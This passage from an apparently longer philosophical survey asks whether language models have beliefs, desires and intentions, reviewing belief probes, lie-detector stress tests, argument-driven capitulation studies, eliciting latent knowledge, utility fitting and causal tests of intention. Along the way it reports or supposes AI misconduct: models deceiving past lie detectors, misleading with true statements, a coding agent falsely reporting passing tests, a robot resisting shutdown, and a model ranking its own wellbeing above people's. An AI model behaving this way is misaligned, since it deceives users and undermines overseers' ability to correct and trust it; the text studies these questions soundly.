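Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1, but they make the second term of the loss 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 make it only 0.0001. The probe therefore learns to give extreme outputs, however uncertain the model is.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracies above 80 per cent on many datasets. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. At two of the three layers they examined, the probe had learned to output nearly 1 for sentences without a "not" and nearly 0 for sentences with one. A probe that does this satisfies the formula almost perfectly but is right only half the time. The step Burns and colleagues had included to hide the grammatical difference didn't work here.

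Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better disguise might work, but they think consistency still can't single out truth. Suppose most people believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains. Then few people believe the opposite, and a probe that tracked popular opinion would give the claim and its negation numbers that add up to 1, as required.

They also explain why even an accurate probe may not be reading the model's beliefs. Imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what his uncle tells him, but his uncle believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. Similarly, a probe picks up whatever helps it predict the labels, which may not be what guides the model.

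### Can a text predictor have beliefs at all?

One explanation for these failures is that the models have no beliefs to find. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether those words are true. He accepted that such a model contains knowledge, but only in the way an encyclopedia does. If someone says Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda, they are speaking figuratively.

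Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system's goal doesn't determine its means, which is also Goldstein and Levinstein's reply to the stochastic parrot objection. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about which firms will do well. Wikipedia also differs from a language model because nothing in it uses the sentence about Burundi to work out what to write next.

The reply shows only that a text predictor *could* have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that an organism sometimes does better with fixed responses than by learning about its surroundings, and training might sometimes favour fixed responses too. Experiments are needed to find out whether training has produced beliefs, and they need a standard for what counts as finding one.

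### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard has four parts: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. An internal state can meet each of them to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that the beliefs a probe identifies should mostly be true on questions the model ought to be able to answer. We ascribe beliefs to a model to explain why it performs well, and false beliefs would rarely explain that. Like Davidson's principle of charity, the criterion applies to easy questions first. Someone interpreting an unknown language would start with sentences about whether it is raining before moving on to monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only *reasonable* beliefs, since someone could train a model on lies. They decided against it because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet.

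A probe's readings must be coherent, because a reading that changes with the wording doesn't show what the model believes. The probe should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite results for a statement and its negation. If it can read a model's belief that Paris is in France and its belief that Proust was a French author, it should also be able to read the model's belief that both are true.

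Herrmann and Levinstein use "uniformity" to mean that the same method of reading beliefs should work for cities, numbers and the qualities of job applicants. Otherwise we could learn nothing about subjects we don't understand from a probe tested on those we do. They call this requirement pragmatic, and it is the least convincing of their requirements as a condition on belief itself. Nobody thinks that a person's beliefs about cities and numbers must take the same form in the brain. A model that fails this test may still have beliefs that we can't read with the same method across subjects.

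The use requirement excludes cases like that of the uncle and his nephew. The model has to rely on the state to produce its output, as people rely on their beliefs when they act. Suppose a prompt says that it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers could then edit the activations that represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they represent the claim as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. This is harder to test than the use of a grammatical feature, because a belief's effect depends on the rest of the system. For example, the same true belief can help an honest speaker inform people or help a liar deceive them.

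In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer adds to, and on individual attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

| Criterion | Mendozza and Søgaard's result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong in large models |
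| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Consistent across subjects when the probe's training data were diverse |
| Use | Pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the model's behaviour |

The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes according to some standard philosophical accounts. One of these is minimal functionalism, under which a state counts as a belief if it plays roughly the role of one.

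This is much better evidence than the early probes, because it combines accuracy with an effect on behaviour. Coherence is the weak point, since the readings are only moderately consistent and by this standard the system has beliefs only to a moderate degree. The result on use also needs care. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the model Llama-3.2 had to estimate the parameters of a normal distribution from samples. Its estimates lay along curved surfaces in the space of activations. Pushing the activations in a straight line took them off the surface and caused unintended changes as well as the intended one. So a change in behaviour after such a push shows that something along that direction matters, but it may not be the belief alone.

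### Lies and pretence

A probe for truth and a probe for belief should give different results when a model is mistaken, and it is unclear what result either should give when the model is playing a part. If a user asks a model to play a conspiracy theorist and it writes that the Moon landings were faked, a lie detector should flag the statement as false, but a probe that tracked the character's opinions would mark it as true.

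von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, and tested eight probes from earlier work. Many failed, especially when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. That pattern makes sense if the probes partly detect the role-play. Such a probe would do well when all the lies come from odd characters and all the truths from ordinary conversations, but it would have nothing to go on when the character stays the same.

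Testing a lie detector properly requires a model that is known to believe the opposite of what it says. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained thirteen models to have hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. It tested four detectors on these models and on 31 models that had simply been told or tempted to lie. On the 31, all four detectors did better the more capable the model was. On the thirteen, every detector that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers). This was partly because Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

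Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. If the traveller asks whether the morning flight is full and her program replies that the evening flight has seats, she may conclude that the morning flight has none. The probe would detect no falsehood because the reply is true. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably mislead people this way.

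### Holding on to basic truths

People's beliefs also last, some longer than others. Most of us would stop believing that a friend lives in Germany as soon as someone told us she had moved, but no stranger could talk us out of believing that 2 + 2 = 4. Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a model's beliefs have to be, although they thought some should perhaps survive new information within a conversation.

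Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested this with five propositions: that the Earth is not flat, that the Apollo landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. They began each conversation with the opposite claim, which the model rejected. They then pressed the model for up to twenty turns by appealing to friendship and trust, arguing that it had no real knowledge, exploiting its earlier concessions and criticising the way it was arguing. They offered no evidence against the propositions. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment, but merely admitting uncertainty did not count.

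All eight models from October 2025 gave in, usually within three to eight turns. Some accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers said that friends should trust each other. After accepting that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o claimed that the horizon is a boundary and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp.

Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship but gave way to a longer argument. The researchers first got a model to concede that its confidence came only from its training data. They then argued that a system that can't check its own reasoning can't justify rejecting any particular claim, including the false one. If the model still held out, they described its rhetorical habits back to it until it gave in. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated basic truths as open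 to debate and gave them up once they ran out of rebuttals.

The study shows that these models could be argued out of saying obvious things, but it is weaker evidence about what they believed. Each model had five attempts at each proposition, and a single failure counted, so the results don't show how often models gave way. The researchers also didn't try the same script on people. A student who has just read Descartes may say she suspends judgment about whether the Earth exists, yet still act as though it does. Sokol and colleagues note that no model, when it capitulated, kept its commitment while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument, but a model that did so wouldn't have counted as capitulating. An earlier abstract of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concluded that all current models fall short of human-level cognition, but that claim is missing from the revised version.

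A model that writes "The Earth is flat" may have changed its belief, or it may be humouring the user. The researchers told the models not to merely play along, but they accept that a model might still do so without saying it was pretending. They suggest checking whether the internal representation of the proposition changes when the model gives way. If a probe still indicated that the model represented the Earth as round, that would suggest pretence. However, von Klinski and colleagues found that many probes fail in this kind of case.

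### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think probes have a more basic problem. They borrow Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A traveller with an important meeting may plan as though her flight will be late, although she believes it will be on time. If her client cancels the meeting, she drops the assumption even though she has learned nothing new about the flight, whereas her belief would change only in response to evidence.

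Friedman and Duede argue that a state of acceptance could pass Herrmann and Levinstein's tests for belief, because it influences what a system does, occurs across many subjects and has to be fairly coherent. We tell acceptance from belief in a person by watching what she does as the evidence and the stakes change. We also use behaviour to identify fragmented beliefs, where a person takes something to be true in one setting but not in another. A probe trained to match the labels "true" and "false" can't distinguish belief, acceptance and fragmented belief. Friedman and Duede compare the search for beliefs inside a model to the study of bird flight, which nobody would understand by examining a feather without having seen a bird fly. They want researchers to begin with behaviour, and to vary the prompts, the tools available to the model, the conversation history and the model's training.

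Herrmann and Levinstein can fairly reply that behaviour is ambiguous too. The core-beliefs study varied the conversation extensively and still couldn't distinguish a changed mind from politeness. Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion already requires a link between the internal state and what the model does. Researchers could combine the two approaches by keeping the evidence that a flight is full constant, raising the stakes of being wrong, and checking whether the probe's reading changes. If it changes with the stakes, the state looks like acceptance, and if it changes only with the evidence, it looks like belief. Friedman and Duede say that designing data for such a test would be a research task in itself, which is an objection to present probes, not to internal evidence as such.

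They are right that language models do more now than they did in 2024. Herrmann and Levinstein preferred internal evidence partly because models then did little except produce text. A model that buys tickets and writes code gives an observer many more choices to interpret.

### Training a model to report its beliefs

Developers could try to train a model to report its beliefs, instead of looking for them inside it. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. It matters most when the model has "latent" knowledge, meaning knowledge that its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that one natural approach can't guarantee success.

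They describe the world as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and from whatever an agent can observe to its decisions. The agent has its own diagram, which represents what it believes. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. In symbols, the answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every alternative *y*′,

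P(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | what the agent observes)

where P is the agent's own probability. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the answer. This suggests rewarding a model for true answers in the hope that it will learn to be honest.

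Suppose developers train a model to say whether pieces of computer code are correct, using a thousand examples that an engineer has labelled without a mistake. A model that reports whether it believes the code is correct gets full marks, and so does one that predicts what the engineer would say, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. The two differ only later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot, which the first model calls incorrect and the second calls correct.

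Their main theorem covers the general case, assuming that the evaluator rewards whatever answer he thinks most likely to be true, that he is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, and that the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training. Under these assumptions, training *may* produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn a pattern in the mistakes, the evaluation simulator scores higher than the honest agent, and every fully capable agent will be a simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect.

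The theorems assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and understand questions about it in the same way. Without that assumption, it would also be unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question that refers to nothing in the agent's picture of the world.

The main result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training does not guarantee honesty, but not how likely training is to fail. Real training methods might also happen to favour honest models over simulators, or the reverse. The theorem covers only methods that depend on how the agent behaves, so it might not apply to rewarding a model according to what a probe detects in its activations. But developers would then need a probe that distinguishes what is true from what the evaluator would call true. If they train the probe on the evaluator's own labels, both interpretations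 of what it detects fit those labels equally well.

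## Whether language models want and intend

A system could represent, or even believe, that a flight is full without wanting anything done about it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models also have desires and intentions. Nearly every theory ties desire and intention to action. An interpretationist looks for behaviour that a goal would explain, and a representationalist looks for an internal state that steadily guides behaviour. A model that pursued one thing when asked politely and the opposite when asked in capital letters would meet neither standard, even if it represented the world well.

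### Goals, memory and wording

A language model by itself only produces text, but producing text can be a way of acting. People resign, buy houses and break off engagements in writing, and Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why someone who acted only through text should lack desires. They also cite experiments with economic games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had already played the other role. Coding agents are better evidence. They break a large job into smaller ones, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the tests fail, and it is natural to explain each step by what the agent is trying to achieve.

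As with the handwritten booking program, the user sets the goal, so the agent's "desire" to finish the job may only be a copy of her instructions. This objection is weak as it stands, because people often acquire desires from requests. A man whose neighbour asks him to feed her cat may come to want the cat fed. The request moves him because he already wanted to be a good neighbour. The closest equivalent in a model is its disposition to do what users ask, which training produced much as upbringing produced the man's. An agent that works for days also has to set many intermediate goals that nobody mentioned to it, although these still serve the user's goal.

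Goldstein and Levinstein also describe agents that start every session with no memory of earlier ones and so never form lasting beliefs. Many agents of late 2026 no longer fit that description, because they keep notes between sessions and work on a task for days. Notes that an agent consults and revises can last as long as a person's memories. But the lasting attitudes then belong to the model and its files together, so anyone who can edit the files can change those attitudes.

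The philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued that the training meant to make models helpful and harmless gives them only shallow tendencies, which vary with the prompt. An agent's behaviour comes from its original training on text, its later training, the operator's standing instructions and the user's request, and none of these clearly ranks above the others. If the traveller asks for the cheapest flight and the operator has told the program to favour a partner airline, its apparent goal may depend on which sentence happens to have more influence. Better memory doesn't solve this problem. People's desires conflict too, so conflict alone is weak evidence that a program has no desires, but most people resolve the same conflict in roughly the same way from one day to the next.

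Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have attitudes. Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal by various means. One reply Goldstein and Levinstein suggest is that each session may be a separate agent. A session playing chess today wants to win, but has no interest in the poem another session wrote yesterday. This explains how a session can stick to a difficult task, but if every rewording produced new goals, the reply would require a new agent for every phrasing.

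A model whose behaviour changes between conversations may still have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. It may contradict itself because it tells each user what they want to hear, in which case the contradictions would be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. Almost any answer might please somebody, so this explanation needs a testable prediction. One such prediction is that the model's answers will follow the user's evident opinions and not the order in which the user lists the options.

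### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences are coherent enough for a utility function to represent them. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and preferred outcomes get higher numbers. No such function exists for someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

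They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Because the answers varied, they usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They then assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

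P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The researchers then check the fitted utilities against other choices.

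The utilities fitted larger models' choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with tea, coffee and water, compared with a quarter if each choice were made by tossing a coin. For larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also use probes to read the utilities from the models' activations. In the two models they checked, the rankings hardly changed when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or put long software logs before the questions.

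They found some of the preferences alarming. To compare the value a model put on lives in different countries, they fitted the curve

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

to its utilities for saving *N* lives in each country, and worked out which numbers of lives had equal utility. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. The same model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly, but they conclude that models have developed value systems that nobody intended.

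### When the model can decline to choose

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a midpoint meaning "no preference", it chose that for every pair. They conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the form of the question. They also gave five models 180 opinion questions, and found that reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the answers by more than the typical gap between countries in human surveys.

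Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They noticed that models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for, and interpreted this as indifference expressed under a forced choice. When each question is asked in both orders, such answers split evenly between the two outcomes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests a related requirement, that a model should choose each of two labels half the time if both stand for the same alternative. But GPT-4o's forced choices between countries did not split evenly, as they should have if it had simply been indifferent.

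So the forced choices do reveal a regularity, but it may reflect only a very weak preference. A shopper might always take the cheaper of two identical cartons of milk, even if the difference is a penny she wouldn't cross the road to save. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have a stronger preference but have learned in training that "no preference" is the acceptable answer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to find out whether a model will act to get what it ranks highly.

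### Working for an outcome, and choosing the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models did better work when it could bring about an outcome they preferred. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had, and these correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told it that if its entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other models judged which piece was better without knowing what the writer had been promised.

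| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first piece won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea to work hard, or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate it.

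The models may not have believed in the sponsor. The harmful outcomes did affect their work, but training could have taught them to respond badly to harmful words whether or not they believed the story. Even so, on the theory that desires are dispositions to act, a ranking that never affects what a model does is not a desire for the top-ranked outcomes. It is more like the opinion of someone who thinks one distant charity is better than another but gives to neither.

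Models may still have desires about what they do themselves. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave twenty models choices between tasks and made them start on the one they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a task and a version twice as long, such as five temperature conversions or ten. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing crossword clues. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgments, and they avoided questions where the honest answer would be unwelcome. Given a choice between its favourite and least favourite kinds of question, a model would typically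 choose the favourite 97 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues told models to write whatever they liked, then worked backwards from the resulting texts to create questions. Nearly every model favoured these questions over the others, which Wang and colleagues call a preference for "leisure". Both the texts and the choices may reflect the same tendency, since a model that tends to produce a certain kind of text could also tend to pick questions that call for it.

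Making the models do the work gives better evidence of what they want than asking for their opinions, but the evidence is weaker than it would be for people. Someone who chooses to do eighty conversions loses part of her afternoon, so her choice is good evidence of what she wants. But whether a model minds doing them is the question in dispute. Still, the model has a stable disposition to choose one task over another, and if desires are dispositions to act, that is enough for it to have desires. Wang and colleagues add that training doesn't obviously explain many of these dispositions, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

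### Intending an outcome

We can't tell which effects of an action an agent intended just from knowing that it wanted to finish a task. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a causal definition. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

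Their simplest case is Bob, who sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him and losing the garage costs him 4:

| | Light the fire | Don't light it |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 6 | 0 |
| He gets the money even without a fire | 6 | 10 |
| The car is destroyed even without a fire | 6 | 0 |

If he were going to get the money anyway, he would rather leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

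Other cases require refinements to the definition. Alice donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and no single reason would have been enough. Under the full definition, she therefore intends the smallest set of outcomes that would remove her reason to donate if they were guaranteed. That set excludes the newsletter she will receive as a donor. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he believed they were two different people. The definition counts the means to an end as intended. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, and if it resists being switched off so that it can finish, it intends to stay on.

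A model's beliefs about causes and effects are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always acts optimally when its circumstances change in this way, and that changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4 by telling it to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user's question already mentioned a banana, but carried on if the question mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first.

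The test was less convincing in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Because its behaviour changed when the user already had the knowledge, the test implies that it had originally intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have realised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the test's conclusion might be correct.

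Sensitivity to wording is a problem here too. If a model can only converse, a researcher can bring about an outcome only by telling the model that it has happened, and the added sentence may have other effects. An agent with tools allows a cleaner test. The researcher could book the traveller's flight through another website and see whether the agent checks her reservations and stops trying to rebook her.

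The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat doesn't turn on the heat in a room that is already warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that this version covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that better fit the model of a rational agent. They define only the intention *with which* an agent acts, not Bratman's intentions for the future. The banana test shows what GPT-4 was aiming at in one exchange. To find out whether an agent that works for days also has intentions in Bratman's sense, researchers would have to check whether its plan keeps it from considering conflicting options, and whether it drops the plan when the plan becomes impossible.

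In 1981 the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that no machine could pass a proper test for intention. On her view, to intend something is to endorse the thought "I shall do it", which requires a first-person perspective that rule-following cannot produce. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) replies that this standard is too strict even for people. A caveman escaping a sabre-toothed tiger would lose seconds if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree". Davidson's account, on which a desire and a belief cause the action, doesn't require this thought. Baker later accepted that a dog digging up a bone reasons from its own point of view without a concept of itself. So her early argument doesn't rule out intentions in machines, though a machine would still need the desire and the belief.

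### From answering questions to having a mind

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from a theory of mind or the details of the software. If these observations are literally true, they argue, ChatGPT has these attitudes, because answering a question implies knowing things, knowledge implies belief, and doing things implies intending to do them.

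The argument depends heavily on its first step. A recorded train timetable also "answers" callers' questions, and nobody infers that it knows anything. Cappelen and Dever would say that the impression of talking to someone doesn't last with such a simple system. It faded quickly with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, but it survives long conversations with current models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) objects that models can become less accurate in long conversations. Even a perfectly consistent model might just be better than ELIZA at creating a false impression. Freire and colleagues prefer to call such systems "agentic tools", which pursue goals with some independence but need not have humanlike intentions. This cautious label leaves open what explains a tool's behaviour when it spends three days trying to repair a program.

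In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) requires three things of a being with free will: it acts on beliefs and desires, it has alternatives to choose from, and those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. A system meets these conditions if we have good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting them. Its mechanical parts don't count against it, since people also consist of mindless cells. List doesn't claim that current systems have free will. His last condition is also useful for judging desires. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman measured fail it for the quality of a model's writing, because changing the promised outcome didn't affect that quality. GPT-4's goal of getting someone to say "banana" comes closer to meeting the condition, because the model's hints depended on whether the person had said it.

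Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is playing a role. On this view, the ambitions a character expresses no more belong to the model than Macbeth's belong to the actor. In their example, a model playing Twenty Questions says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. The model never settled on an object, and Bratman thought that settling a question is a large part of what an intention does.

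Role play is a good explanation for much of what chatbots say about themselves. It is less reassuring when agents can act, because a program playing a reckless trader can lose real money. To predict what it will buy next, its owner has to know what the character wants. The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor still has desires of his own after the play, and it is unclear what, if anything, the model wants when it isn't playing a character.

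*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), explains why this is so hard to settle. We know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety, so we can work out their beliefs from what they do. With a language model, both beliefs and goals are uncertain. We can't take its goal to be reducing errors in training, just as we can't assume that animals think about how to spread their genes.

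Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests passed when two failed. It may want to deceive its user, it may have misread the results, or it may have learned that such reports usually follow finished work. Smith and colleagues compare a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be exploiting its owner's false belief, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, the owner could look sceptical and see whether the dog tries something else. Smith and colleagues expect agents to be easier to study than chatbots in one respect, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. But an agent's behaviour in real tasks also has many more possible explanations.

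### The weights, the session or the character

It is also unclear what "it" refers to in "it wants to rebook me". One candidate is the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that stay the same in every conversation. But two programs might use the same weights, one trying to buy a used car cheaply and the other trying to sell that car at a high price. It would be odd to say that the weights want both a low price and a high one.

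If each session has its own attitudes, as Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply suggests, there is a buyer and a seller with opposed goals. But sessions can't explain the preferences Wang and colleagues found, since a model showed the same ones across many separate trials. These preferences seem to belong to the weights, or to the character the model normally plays. A character can appear in any number of sessions. An operator can change its name and temperament by editing a few lines of instructions, and a different model could then play it.

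For agents that keep memories, another candidate is the whole system of model, files and harness. If the traveller's provider replaces the model overnight, the new model may read the old one's notes and carry out the old one's plan, even though the new model prefers different tasks.

Different attitudes can belong to different candidates. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that lasting representations are in the weights and passing ones in the activations. More generally, it makes sense to ascribe an attitude to whatever stays the same throughout the behaviour that the attitude explains. The aversion to tedious work would then belong to the weights or the usual character, the goal of beating someone at chess to the session, and a plan that lasts three days to the system with the files. Under this rule, no single self has all of these attitudes in the way a person would.

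### Desire and moral status

Some philosophers think a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it wants. If they are right, frustrating a machine's desires could harm it. Goldstein and Levinstein note that harm may require something more, such as consciousness, and Wang and colleagues avoid that question by studying only dispositions to choose. A model's disposition to avoid alphabetizing is therefore weak evidence that the work makes its life worse.

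Anyone who thinks language models might have desires also needs to know whether those desires belong to the session or to the weights. If they belong to the session, ending a conversation halfway through a chess game might leave a desire permanently frustrated, and this could happen millions of times a day. The weights, by contrast, stay the same when a conversation ends.

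## Whether human attitudes can be written as logical formulas

The traveller herself has beliefs, desires and intentions, and her program needs some record of them to serve her well. She may want to reach Vienna by Friday evening, wrongly believe that her meeting starts at nine, and intend to see her sister beforehand. The handwritten booking program stored its own beliefs and goals as formulas, so a programmer might try to store hers the same way. Logicians have been writing human attitudes as formulas since at least 1962, when Jaakko Hintikka published *Knowledge and Belief*. They hoped that the right logic would let us calculate the rest of a person's beliefs and intentions from some of them.

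### Belief and possible worlds

Hintikka defined belief in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. On his definition, a person believes *p* if *p* is true in every world compatible with what she believes. For example, someone who believes that a flight is full has ruled out every world in which it has a free seat.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, explain belief with a poker player who writes down every possible deal and discards the ones that conflict with what she knows. The same method can be applied to a smaller game, in which Anna and Ben each take a card from a pack of three (an ace, a king and a queen) and leave the last one face down. There are six possible deals. Anna sees that she has the ace, which leaves two deals, one where Ben has the king and one where he has the queen. She has the ace in both, so she believes that she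 has it. Ben has the king in only one, so she neither believes that he has it nor believes that he doesn't. In both deals Ben has seen his own card, so she also believes that he knows whether he has the king.

The definition gives the right answer about all three beliefs. It doesn't assume that Anna has a stack of paper in her head, so it works for any believer, whatever their brain is like.

### Logical omniscience

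Write B(*p*) for "she believes *p*", and *p* → *q* for "if *p*, then *q*". The trouble takes four lines to derive:

1. Suppose B(*p*) and B(*p* → *q*).
2. Then *p* and *p* → *q* are both true in every world compatible with her beliefs.
3. In any world where both are true, *q* is true.
4. So *q* is true in every world compatible with her beliefs, which means B(*q*).

A truth of logic holds in every possible world, so on the possible-worlds account a person believes every truth of logic. Suppose she believes *p*, and *q* follows logically from *p*. Then *p* → *q* is a truth of logic, so she believes that too, and therefore believes *q*. She thus believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, which logicians call logical omniscience.

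No human being believes everything that follows logically from their beliefs. Wooldridge and Jennings give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which follows from Peano's axioms, a few simple statements about whole numbers. Under Hintikka's definition, anyone who accepted the axioms in 1900 already believed the theorem, although nobody proved it until the 1990s.

The logic describes people with conflicting beliefs even less accurately. Suppose the traveller believes that her meeting is on Friday, that it is on the 12th, and that the 12th is a Thursday. No world is compatible with all three beliefs, so every sentence is vacuously true in all compatible worlds, and she counts as believing every sentence. Logicians usually prevent this with an extra axiom that nobody's beliefs conflict. Wooldridge and Jennings find that axiom reasonable, but people often hold conflicting beliefs for years without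 noticing.

### Three repairs

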